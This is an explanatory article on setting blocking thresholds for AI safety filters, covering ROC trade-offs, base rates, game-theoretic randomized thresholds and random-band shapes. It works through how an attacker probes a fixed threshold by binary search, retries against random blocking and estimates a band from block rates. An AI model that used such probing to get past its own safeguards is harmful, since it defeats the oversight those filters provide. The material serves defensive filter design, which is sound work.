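# Random and adaptive blocking thresholds for AI safety filters

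## How a filter threshold works and what probing reveals

A safety filter is a program that screens what people send to an AI language model, or what the model sends back, and stops the exchanges that look dangerous. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training has gaps, and the filter serves as a separate second check. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such filters, describes filtering as a function with two results, allow and block, where a block replaces the model's answer with a stock refusal. Some services use a softer block. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker model answers it and the user sees a notice of the switch (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

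Behind the allow or block there is usually a number. The filter gives each request a score, where higher means more likely harmful, and blocks every request whose score is at or above a threshold. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026) the score is a probability between 0 and 1, which comes from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, instead have a language model rate how suspicious a conversation looks from 1 to 10, and average several ratings. A filter with one unchanging threshold is a fixed filter: the same request always gets the same answer. (Averaged ratings can wobble a little between runs, so in practice this is an approximation, though a close enough one to reason with.)

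### False positives, missed attacks and the curve between them

A filter can block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a missed attack). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Reflex-Guard* compares a threshold of 0.03, which blocks more prompts and risks more false positives, with one of 0.50, which blocks fewer legitimate prompts but may miss some harmful ones.

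The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of harmful requests that the filter catches (vertical axis) against the share of legitimate requests that it blocks (horizontal axis). If the threshold is so high that no request reaches it, the filter blocks nothing, and the point sits in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right until, at the top right, the filter blocks everything. A good filter's curve climbs steeply at the start, while a filter that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing. Pramod and colleagues measured areas of 0.95 and 0.99, on two types of attack, for filters that evaluated what an AI agent was doing. Filters that evaluated the wording of incoming text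 reached only 0.52 when the malicious instruction arrived inside a document or tool result.

The area under the curve is a poor guide for choosing a threshold, because it averages over the whole curve and real services use only the small part where false positives are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic sets its filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The thresholds were chosen to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Anthropic's previous generation of filters had refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited their use; the new system flags 0.05%. Academic tests often use much higher false positive rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports catch rates at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and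 Pramod and colleagues allow any rate under 10%. Even a 1% rate means wrongly blocking 10,000 of every million harmless requests.

At that left edge, it matters a lot whether the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that reasons in words before giving its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost nothing in between for a threshold to separate. With false positives limited to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A designer needs to check the spread of scores before trying anything subtle near the threshold, since a random band (a range of scores within which the filter blocks only some of the time) does nothing if no request scores inside it.

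Service operators can reduce false positives in two ways, which company announcements tend not to distinguish clearly. They can raise the threshold, which moves the operating point down the existing curve and misses more attacks, or they can build a better scorer, which raises the curve itself. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filter very cautious at first. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a drop of about 85% in biology requests sent to the weaker model. Most of that drop seems to come from a better scorer, since the company rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier on them. For Fable 5.2, Le Goff (2026), in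 *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, reports Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocks than in Fable 5.1. Readers cannot tell from a fall in blocks alone which method the company used.

### An example filter, and why most blocks hit legitimate users

Round numbers make the trade easier to follow. Take an invented fixed filter whose scores run from 0 to 100 and which blocks at 70. Out of every million legitimate requests, 993,000 score below 60. The rest fall as follows, evenly within each range:

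| Score | Legitimate requests per million | Per point of score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 70 to 80 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 80 to 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

The example filter blocks the 3,000 legitimate requests in the last two rows, a false positive rate of 0.30%. This rate is at least plausible, since it lies between the two Anthropic figures above. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 65 would add 2,000 false positives and bring the rate to 0.50%. Raising it to 75 would remove 1,000 and bring the rate to 0.20%. Each further step down blocks more additional legitimate requests than the one before, because legitimate requests are more common at lower scores.

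When misuse is rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be legitimate even if it blocks only 0.30% of legitimate requests. Suppose that 100 harmful requests arrive alongside the million legitimate ones, and the filter catches 90 of the harmful ones. It then blocks 3,090 requests, 97% of which are legitimate. If there are 1,000 harmful requests and the filter catches 900, legitimate requests still make up 77% of the blocks. The blocks split evenly only when about one request in 300 is harmful.

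People reliably get this wrong, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the sick. The paper then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

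The paper's arithmetic still holds, and it has reappeared in work on language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an AI model's unethical actions before they happen, assumes that 8% of cases are bad, a far higher share than in either example above. Even so, most of the flags raised by two of the monitors it tested, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, were false alarms.

Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. When a filter blocks automatically, no officer is involved, and the burden of false alarms falls on users instead. The same arithmetic makes a single flag (a record that the filter found a request suspicious) weak evidence against the sender, which matters a lot for any design that counts flags against an account.

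### What probing reveals

Textbooks have a rule for choosing the threshold. It says to find the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

(cost of a false positive × share of legitimate requests) ÷ (cost of a missed attack × share of harmful requests).

If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive, the designer should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least about ten points of catch rate. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, point out that this rule assumes nobody reacts to the filter. An attacker who does react can craft attacks that score just below a fixed threshold.

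An attacker has to find the threshold to use that room. Probing means submitting many requests to learn where the filter blocks, and it works only if the attacker can tell from the answers when the filter has acted. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone who asked for help developing advanced language models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible and explained why it had been hidden in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hiding the safeguard hinders probing, but it also prevents legitimate users from knowing when the filter has acted on them, and Anthropic called the hidden version the wrong tradeoff. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false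 positives while the company refined its filters.

A prober who can see whether each request is blocked can locate a fixed threshold quickly. The search is easiest if the prober can produce a request with any score. Outside language models, an attacker guessing passwords, the running example of Lisý and colleagues, has nearly this much control because they choose how many guesses to make per second. Against the example filter, the prober starts knowing only that the threshold lies between 0 and 100, and submits a request that scores 50. It passes, so the threshold is higher. A request at 75 is blocked, so the threshold lies between 50 and 75. Each submission at the midpoint halves the remaining interval, which is 100 ÷ 2ⁿ points wide after *n* submissions. Ten submissions narrow it to a little under 0.1 point. For the example filter, the final interval runs from 69.92 to 70.02, and the search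 takes five blocks and five passes.

Real probers have a much harder task because they don't see scores and can't raise or lower a request's score without changing something else about it. The ten-step search is best treated as a lower bound on the effort needed to find a fixed threshold. It mainly shows that keeping the number 70 secret offers little protection by itself.

### Finding the threshold and getting something past it

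A prober may want to learn where the threshold is, or may only want to get one harmful request through. These goals are easy to confuse, and a defence against one can make the other easier to achieve.

Knowing that the threshold is 70 helps an attacker only if something harmful can score 69. Anthropic's safety margin is meant to prevent this, since a request that scores just below a very cautious threshold is probably harmless. An attacker who wants only one success doesn't need to know the threshold, because one lucky submission is enough. Even then, the model may refuse. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model produces the harmful content.

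Testing organised by Cunningham and colleagues gives a sense of how hard it is to get past a real filter. Hired testers sent 695,000 queries to Anthropic's earlier system and found 13 serious weaknesses, about one per 53,000 queries. Against a newer design they found two in 226,000, or one per 113,000. A weakness counted as serious only if the same technique drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, which is harder than getting one request through. The figures therefore don't measure how many queries a single success takes, but they show that a real search can take far more than ten steps.

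Suppose the example filter lets a request that scores 72 through one time in five, with a new random draw at each submission. Someone trying to find the threshold then gets inconsistent answers and has to submit far more requests. But someone who needs only one success can resend the same request, which will get through in five tries on average, whereas the fixed filter would block it every time.

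Designers can modify a fixed filter in three main ways in response to probing. They can randomise, as in the last example. They can have the filter take earlier requests into account, so that it can treat a tenth submission near the threshold differently from a first. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests. Or they can adjust the threshold to how far they trust the user. According to a help page for two other Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic is refining its safeguards by "factoring in a range of account trust signals".

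Remembering past blocks works well against the ten-step search, which produces five blocks in quick succession, but does little to stop a harmful request that passes on the first try. Setting the threshold by trust makes either aim harder for a stranger, but a stranger who gets hold of a trusted account faces a looser threshold than before.

Any of these can raise the number of false positives, and they also reduce consistency and predictability, which a fixed filter provides with little effort. Consistency means that the same request gets the same answer, whoever sends it and whenever. Predictability means that a user or an outside tester can work out in advance what the filter will do. A filter can have one without the other. A fixed threshold that the company keeps secret is consistent, but outsiders can't predict its answer to a borderline request. A published rule that lowers the threshold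 after three blocks is predictable but inconsistent, because a request that passed in the morning may fail in the afternoon.

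## Deciding whether a random threshold is worth having

With a random threshold, chance decides whether some legitimate users get an answer, so a designer should know how much the randomness helps. Lisý and colleagues analyzed this question for network security in 2014, modeling the choice of threshold as a game between a defender and an attacker who knows how the filter works. The detectors in their experiment are long out of date, but the game requires only a score, a threshold and an attacker who reacts. Researchers have continued to refine the theory, as recently as 2025.

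### The game and its payoffs

The defender picks the threshold the filter will apply. The attacker guesses that threshold and launches the strongest attack that would pass if the guess were right. The attack gets through if the real threshold is at least as high as the guess, and otherwise the filter catches it. A stronger attack is more rewarding but easier to detect, such as one that tries more passwords per second.

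| | Attack gets through | Filter catches the attack | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | gains *r*, which grows with strength | loses *p* | 0 |
| Defender | pays the background cost plus the cost of the missed attack | pays the background cost | pays the background cost |

The background cost consists of the filter's false positives and the attacks it misses from people who would attack the same way whatever the threshold. The penalty *p* is the same for weak and strong attacks. In the password example, the attacker's penalty is losing an internet address when the defender blocks it.

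The example filter, which has a threshold of 70, shows why mixing thresholds can help. Suppose an attack that scores 69 is worth 10 to the attacker, a weaker version that scores 59 is worth 4, and the attacker loses 2 if caught. The attacker sends the stronger version against the fixed filter and gains 10. The defender could force the attacker to use the weaker version by permanently lowering the threshold to 60, but that would raise false positives from 3,000 to 7,000 per million legitimate requests.

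The defender could also use 60 only some of the time, with probability *q*, and 70 otherwise. The attacker then gains 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 10 − 12*q*, on average from the stronger attack and always gains 4 from the weaker one. These are equal at *q* = 0.5, so if the filter uses 60 slightly more than half the time, the weaker attack is the better choice. False positives then average about 5,000, compared with 7,000 if the filter always uses 60. If the attacker loses 20 instead of 2 when caught, the filter needs to use 60 only about 20% of the time, and false positives fall to about 3,800.

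### How likely a catch has to be

To stop the attack altogether, the defender has to make it worth less than nothing. Let *D* be the chance that the filter catches an attack of a given strength. The attacker's average gain is

(1 − *D*) × *r* − *D* × *p*.

Staying away brings 0, so the attack doesn't pay once this expression is zero or less. Collecting the terms in *D* gives the deterrence condition:

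*D* ≥ *r* ÷ (*r* + *p*).

To deter an attack worth 10, the filter has to catch it 83% of the time if the penalty is 2, 67% if it is 5, and 33% if it is 20. With no penalty, the filter has to catch it every time, so the threshold may as well be fixed. An attack worth 1 has to be caught only 33% of the time, even when the penalty is 2. The required chance rises smoothly with the reward, and Lisý and colleagues prove that matching it exactly can take infinitely many thresholds. They calculate that a grid of about 120 is enough to guarantee a result within 5% of the best possible.

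The condition assumes a single kind of attacker, whose reward and penalty the defender knows. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow for several kinds, and for a defender who would rather tolerate some gain to the attacker than pay for full deterrence. If the defender tolerates an average gain of *G*, the filter should catch the attack with probability

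(*r* − *G*) ÷ (*r* + *p*).

Setting *G* to 0 gives the deterrence condition. Setting it to 4, with a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, gives the 50% blocking probability in the worked example. If several kinds of attacker might be behind a request, the filter uses the highest probability required for any of them. The filter computes this probability for each request, draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, and blocks the request if the probability is at or above the threshold. This is a random threshold applied to an unusual score, which measures how much a request would be worth to an attacker. How common the request is among legitimate users matters only for choosing *G*.

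Roussillon and Loiseau tested random blocking on 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in 2013. A thief gains the full amount if a payment goes through and loses nothing if the bank blocks it, while each valid payment the bank blocks costs it a fixed fraction of the amount. The filter flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when that fraction was 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it was 7.4%. Neither filter deters thieves, since they have nothing to lose, but each caps a thief's average gain, at about €70 for the 0.6% fraction and €630 for the 7.4% fraction. Trying a larger amount doesn't raise that average.

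### Announcing the odds

Lisý and colleagues solve two versions of their game. In the first, the players move at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. In the second, the defender publicly commits to a set of odds but keeps each draw secret, and the attacker then chooses the best reply. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. This version suits a filter whose workings people know, since an attacker may even run a copy of it to test attacks.

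Announcing the odds of each threshold helps the defender. In the solutions that Lisý and colleagues computed, the attacker responds to announced odds with the weakest attack in play, the one that passes under every threshold the defender uses. When the odds are not announced, the attacker has to randomise too, and spreads attacks almost evenly over all those thresholds. Some of these attacks are therefore strong, which is the main reason the defender loses more.

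The advantage disappears if the defender can't be held to the announcement. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a small example. Half the applicants have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a 2 and are qualified. Changing a 1 into a 2 costs an applicant half of what acceptance is worth. Any fixed rule is right only 50% of the time, because if it accepts only 2s, every 1 changes to a 2. A rule that always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 half the time is right 75% of the time, because the better odds no longer justify the cost of changing. But once everyone reports honestly, the decision-maker can do better by breaking the promise and rejecting every 1. Braverman and Garg prove that in their setting, whenever a random rule beats every fixed one, the decision-maker has an incentive to abandon it.

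Once the strong attacks have stopped, the low threshold seems to do nothing except block legitimate users, and someone on the filter team will eventually propose dropping it.

The value of announcing the odds depends on how directly the two sides' interests conflict. In the game of Lisý and colleagues, the defender gains nothing from the attacker's penalty, so their interests are not exactly opposed and announcing the odds helps the defender. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, each attack's outcome is a loss to one side and an equal gain to the other, and the defender's best odds are the same whether or not they are announced. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) has a similar result for attackers who make small changes to an input. The lowest error that a defender can guarantee with published odds equals the highest that an attacker can force without knowing the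 classifier, so keeping the odds secret does not help the defender in games of this kind.

### What the experiment found

In their experiment, Lisý and colleagues used ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector. They set the penalty for a false positive at 15, to reflect how far harmless traffic outnumbers attacks. The attacker's penalty was 2, and the reward was up to 10 for the strongest attack. Half the attackers adapted to the filter and half didn't. The defender had 11 thresholds to choose from. The researchers looked most closely at two detectors, one for password cracking and one for Skype "supernodes", the computers that relayed other users' Skype traffic.

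When the defender announced the odds, it used the threshold with the lowest total cost against non-adapting attackers 54% of the time, and a range of lower thresholds the rest of the time. The chance of facing a lower threshold led the adapting attacker to more than halve the attack's strength. For both detectors, the defender's total cost fell by more than 10% compared with the best fixed threshold. Across 34 further ROC curves, the reduction was 5% to 20% (15% on average) with announced odds and 0.5% to 14% (9% on average) without.

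Much of the benefit of randomizing is available with only two thresholds. When Lisý and colleagues limited the defender to two, randomizing between them still reduced the defender's losses substantially. They then varied the penalty from 0.1 to 20. As it rose, the defender's losses fell and the lower threshold was needed less often. At penalties of 5 or more, the attacker gave up entirely if the defender used the lowest threshold often enough.

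Later experiments on other tasks also favoured randomness. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017) reports a better trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms in spam filtering, malware detection and handwritten digit recognition. All of these experiments are old, and none involved a filter for a language model.

### How well the game fits an AI filter

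The savings come with more false positives than a consumer service could accept. One threshold in the password-cracking solution has a false positive rate of nearly 0.8, and the defender uses it 13.5% of the time, so that threshold alone would block almost 11% of all legitimate requests. Anthropic's newest weapons filter flags 0.05% of traffic, about 200 times less. An intrusion-detection team might accept such a solution because its false alarms go into an analyst's queue.

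A service that weighs false positives much more heavily would get a different solution. Lisý and colleagues prove that a sensible defender never uses a threshold whose false positives alone cause more loss than the best fixed threshold does in total, attacks included. For a chatbot with millions of ordinary users, this rules out most of the low thresholds and probably much of the benefit of randomizing. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) gives a more direct way to enforce limits like this. It separates learning, which estimates what attackers want, from the operational decision, which may be random but must stay within the operator's constraints. For an AI filter, the obvious constraint is a cap on false positives. The full problem is too large to solve directly, so the paper gives a method for finding nearly optimal probabilities.

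The game also gives each attacker one attempt and no chance to learn. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study an attacker who first watches a filter's answers and builds an imitation of it. If the filter is fixed and the defender could learn it efficiently from data, the attacker can efficiently copy it as closely as desired. If the filter picks at random between two classifiers, the best imitation still gets some answers wrong. The share it gets wrong is

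Δ × min(*q*, 1 − *q*),

where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and *q* is the chance of using one of them. A fair coin makes the error as large as it can be, but it's still only half of Δ. In their tests on the Enron emails, randomising did spoil the imitations, and the benefit faded as the defender trained on more data, because the two classifiers grew more alike.

Two thresholds on the same score are very much alike. Thresholds of 65 and 70 on the example filter disagree about 2,000 legitimate requests in a million, so an imitation need be wrong on only about 0.1% of them. (That understates the nuisance a little, since all the errors fall between 65 and 70, where the attacker most wants to be right.)

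### Whether a fixed filter can always do as well

Theorists have published what look like opposite answers to whether randomness helps the defender. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Randomization matters* that it does. In their model, a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and the attacker may alter each input slightly but incurs a small penalty for doing so. They prove that no pair of fixed strategies is stable, because the attacker or the defender can always do better by switching. They also show how to improve on any fixed classifier. The defender works out the best attack on it, finds the classifier that does best against that attack, and then chooses between the two at random, using the original most of the time. An attack built for one of them tends to fail on the other.

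In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, such a mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. The theorem still holds, but according to *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023), later work showed that the method of training the mixture was inadequate.

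Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that with two classes, such as allow and block, every random classifier has a fixed counterpart that does at least as well under attack, which seems to argue against a random threshold. A random filter blocks each request with some probability. Each cutoff on that probability, such as 10% or 50%, defines a fixed filter that blocks every request above it. An attacker facing the random filter looks for the version of a request with the lowest chance of being blocked, and that version is also the best choice against every one of these fixed filters. So the random filter's error under attack is no lower than the fixed filters' average error, and at least one fixed filter does at least as well as that average.

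Random thresholds on a single score do especially badly against an attacker. Choosing at random between two classifiers helps most when an attacker can fool either one but can't fool both with the same input. In one example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the best single straight-line classifier is wrong a third of the time under attack, while a coin toss between two such classifiers is wrong a quarter of the time. Thresholds of 60 and 70 can't produce this situation, because a request that scores 59 passes both. For nested classifiers like these, where one blocks everything the other blocks, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues find that a mixture does exactly as well as the average of its members, so always using the better threshold does at least as well as any mixture of the two.

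Both sets of proofs are correct, but they make different assumptions about what an attacker loses by altering a request. In the 2023 result, the attacker loses nothing up to some limit, so always goes to the limit. In the 2020 result, each alteration reduces the attacker's gain, so an attack that works only part of the time may not be worth it. Braverman and Garg's applicants also lose something by changing their single feature, and a random rule does better than a fixed one there. The mixture of 60 and 70 in the worked example does better too, because an attacker who retreats to a score of 59 gives up 6 of the 10 points of reward. If the attacker lost nothing by retreating, they would always do it, and the occasional low threshold would give the defender no advantage over a fixed filter.

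The newest theoretical result lies between the two. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) note that the best random classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, because it can put all its probability on a single classifier. They prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed classifier still makes mistakes once people have adapted to it, and if there are at least two equally good fixed classifiers that people would evade in different ways. They expect this where the data are redundant, so that equally good classifiers can rely on different features. That fits two filters that examine different things, such as the wording of a request and the account's recent behaviour, much better than it fits two thresholds on one score.

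Even there, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note, a fixed, weighted vote among several classifiers can match a random choice among them, although the vote has to run every classifier on every request. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to turn a random filter into a fixed one, which is to store a number of random draws in advance and answer every request by majority vote over them. With enough draws, the fixed version's losses under attack stay close to those of the random one. The paper's motivation is that in critical decisions the same input should always get the same label. Braverman and Garg point out that the law sometimes requires this too, and Geary and Gouk expect existing regulation to limit the use of random classifiers in some fields.

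### A test for when to randomise

A random threshold is worth considering when attackers must give something up to get a lower score, lose something that matters to them when they are blocked, and can't easily try again.

Misuse that varies in amount often meets the strength requirement. Guessing passwords faster or charging more to a stolen card gains the attacker more but is easier to detect, so a lower threshold reduces the harm. This may not be true of requests for dangerous instructions. If a version that scores 60 gets the same answer as one that scores 90, the attacker loses nothing by lowering the score, and the 2023 result applies.

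Vorobeychik and Li recommend choosing between two classifiers with a fair coin against targeted attacks, and usually not randomizing against indiscriminate ones such as most spam. This seems to conflict with the results of Lisý and colleagues, where randomness helped because attackers adjusted to the odds. The indiscriminate attackers in Vorobeychik and Li's models don't adjust, but a real spammer may well do so, and the choice depends on whether the attacker tunes the attack to the filter. Even against targeted attacks, the gain from a fair coin is modest. If two filters disagree on 20% of inputs, a fair coin between them stops an attack built for one of them only about 10% of the time.

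The penalty for being blocked has to be large compared with the reward for getting through. If an attacker gains 1,000 from a success and loses 20 from a block, the filter has to catch the attack 98% of the time to deter them, which is hardly different from a fixed block. Losing an account is a real penalty only if a new one is hard to get, and legitimate users also lose their accounts when the filter is wrong about them.

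Retries matter because the calculation includes a penalty for every failed attempt. If attackers can retry without penalty and each attempt gets a new random threshold, they can get a request through just by resending it.

By this test, a limit on bulk abuse by paying, identified customers is a good candidate for a random threshold. A filter against weapons instructions on a service with free accounts is a poor one, and its designer would do better with a lower fixed threshold that produces the same number of false positives.

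## Choosing the width and shape of the random band

A designer who randomises must choose the width of the random band, which is the range of scores that get a random answer, and its shape, which is how likely a block is at each of those scores. Engineers at the electronics company Philips worked on both choices in the late 1990s, for a device meant to stop people copying protected pictures and films.

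### The watermark detector

A watermark here is a pattern, too faint to see, that a publisher adds to a picture. A home recorder could calculate how closely a picture matched the pattern and refuse to copy it if the result exceeded a threshold. This is effectively a fixed filter, with the closeness of the match as the score and the refusal to copy as the block.

Anyone who owned the recorder could test it in private, altering a picture a little at a time and watching the answers until they learned the pattern well enough to remove it. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, calculated that each test reveals up to one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The ten-step search against the example filter gets the full bit at every step.

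Linnartz, Maes and colleagues (2002) patented a remedy in US patent 6,415,040, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*. Their detector always reports a watermark above an upper threshold, never reports one below a lower threshold, and answers at random in between. The inventors expected this to increase an attacker's work by several orders of magnitude, but the patent contains no experiment to support that.

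### Three shapes for the band

Let *a* be the bottom of the band, *b* the top, and *p*(*s*) the chance that the filter blocks a request with score *s*. The patent describes three shapes for *p* between *a* and *b*. For the example filter, with a band from 60 to 80, they work out as follows.

| Shape | Chance of a block inside the band | At 65 | At 70 | At 75 | False positives per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
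| Step | ½ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4,000 |
| Linear | (*s* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 3,500 |
| Raised cosine | ½ − ½ cos(π(*s* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)) | 15% | 50% | 85% | about 3,360 |

The step is the simplest shape. It amounts to tossing a coin between thresholds of 60 and 80, the same kind of mixture as the 60-and-70 filter in the game of Lisý and colleagues. Its weakness, as Linnartz and colleagues explain, is that an attacker can easily find the top of the band. Every request above 80 fails and half of those just below 80 pass, so the first pass is a good sign that the score has only just dropped under 80.

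The linear shape removes that sudden change. The filter still blocks almost every request that scores just below 80, and passes become gradually more common as scores fall. The designer can implement this by adding a random number between 0 and 20 to each score and blocking the request if the sum reaches 80. This is equivalent to drawing a new threshold between 60 and 80 for every request.

The raised cosine is an S-shaped curve that changes even more gradually than the linear shape near both ends of the band. The inventors call it the best shape but do not derive it. Suppose a prober starts at 80 and lowers the score by 0.1 at a time until something passes. On average, the first pass comes at about 79.8 with the step, 78.3 with the linear shape and 76.7 with the raised cosine. The prober therefore learns less from the first pass about where the band ends with the linear shape, and least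 with the raised cosine.

The raised cosine also blocks the fewest legitimate requests of the three shapes. Legitimate requests are twice as common between 60 and 70 as between 70 and 80, and this curve blocks the least in the lower half of the band. If legitimate requests were spread evenly across the band, all three shapes would produce the same number of false positives.

(The patent also covers a version in which the same picture always gets the same answer. Until the next section, assume a new draw at every submission.)

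### Where to put the band

The shape of the band matters less than its position. On the example filter, a linear band can sit across the old threshold of 70, entirely below it, or entirely above it. The fair comparison for each placement is the fixed threshold that produces the same number of false positives, because both filters then burden legitimate users equally.

| Band | False positives per million | Fixed threshold with as many | Band blocks more at | Band blocks less at | Legitimate requests that trade places |
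|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 3,500 | 68.75 | 60 to 68.75 | 68.75 to 80 | 766 |
| 60 to 70 | 5,000 | 65 | 60 to 65 | 65 to 70 | 500 |
| 70 to 80 | 2,000 | 75 | 70 to 75 | 75 to 80 | 250 |

The first row comes from adding up three ranges. On average, the filter blocks a quarter of the 4,000 legitimate requests that score between 60 and 70 (1,000), three quarters of the 2,000 between 70 and 80 (1,500), and all 1,000 above 80. The total is 3,500, and a fixed threshold would have to be 1.25 points below 70 to match it.

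The last column counts the people whom the randomness helps or hurts. Compared with a fixed threshold of 68.75, the widest band blocks 766 legitimate requests that would have passed and passes 766 that would have been blocked. The newly blocked requests had lower scores than the newly passed ones, so on average the filter had less reason to suspect them.

The band shifts blocks among harmful requests in the same way. Those that score between 60 and 68.75 now have a chance of being blocked, which rises with the score to 44%. Those that score between 68.75 and 80 now have a chance of passing, which falls from 56% to zero. If senders don't react to the filter, this change hurts the defender. In any useful filter the ratio of harmful to legitimate requests rises with the score, so moving blocks from high scores to low ones catches fewer harmful requests for the same number of legitimate requests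 blocked. If harmful requests were spread evenly from 60 to 80, the fixed threshold would catch 56% of them and the band 50%. In practice more of them probably score near the top, which makes the gap wider.

The band does better against an attacker who tunes a request to the filter and loses something when blocked. A request that scores 68.7 always passes the fixed threshold but passes the band 57% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the band, the attacker has to lower the score to 62. If that makes the request less useful, as with the slower password guessing in the previous section, the defender benefits.

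The band from 60 to 70 is the cautious choice because it keeps every block that the original filter made. It adds 2,000 false positives to the original 3,000, the same number that a fixed threshold of 65 would add. Which is better depends on how the harmful requests score. The fixed threshold stops every request that scores from 65 to 70, while the band stops three quarters of those and a quarter of the requests that score between 60 and 65.

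Placing the band from 70 to 80 relaxes the original filter, which blocked everything in that range. This removes 1,000 of the original 3,000 false positives, but a harmful request that scores 72 now passes four times out of five. The band is still stricter at that score than a fixed threshold of 75, which would let the request through every time. At 77 the band is looser, because it lets through three requests in ten and the fixed threshold blocks them all.

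If an attacker can resend a request without penalty, all these comparisons get worse for the defender, because every request that scores below the top of the band eventually gets through. The widest band then stops no more attacks than a fixed threshold of 80, which produces only 1,000 false positives instead of the band's 3,500. The designer should therefore choose the top of the band first, at a score below which they could accept any request eventually passing.

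### What one answer teaches a prober

The band does protect the location of the threshold well. To see how well, suppose a prober knows the shape of the band and wants to find out where in it a particular request falls. The prober learns little from one answer, since a request anywhere in the band can be blocked or passed. So the prober submits the request many times and looks at the share of blocks.

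At the centre of the linear band from 60 to 80, the filter blocks 50% of submissions on average. After 100 submissions, the prober's estimate of this share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The chance of a block rises by 5 percentage points for each point of score, so that error corresponds to 1 point of score. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of submissions, so reducing it to 0.1 point takes 10,000 submissions. With the fixed filter, the prober found the threshold to about that precision after ten submissions.

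Statisticians call the general form of this calculation Fisher information. For a block-or-pass answer it is

*I*(*s*) = *p*′(*s*)² ÷ (*p*(*s*) × (1 − *p*(*s*))),

where *p*′ is the slope of the blocking curve at that score. The top of the fraction measures how much the odds change when the score changes, and the bottom measures how noisy a single answer is. After *n* submissions the error is about 1 ÷ √(*nI*), and no method of analysing the answers can reliably beat that. At the centre of the band the slope is 1/20 and *p* is ½, so *I* is 0.0025 ÷ 0.25, or 0.01, and an error of 0.1 needs *n* = 10,000 as before.

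The arithmetic is the same for a prober who knows the scores and is looking for the band, because only the distance between the score and the band matters. About half of those 10,000 submissions are also blocked, a pattern that a filter with a record across requests would almost certainly detect.

Doubling the width of a linear band makes the search four times as long, because the information at the centre of a band of width *w* is 4 ÷ *w*². On the example filter, a band from 65 to 75 produces 3,250 false positives and requires 2,500 submissions, while a band from 60 to 80 produces 3,500 and requires 10,000. The fixed threshold of 70, at the centre of both, produces 3,000. Hiding the threshold therefore adds relatively few false positives here, and the main drawback is that harmful requests scoring between 70 and 80 now sometimes pass.

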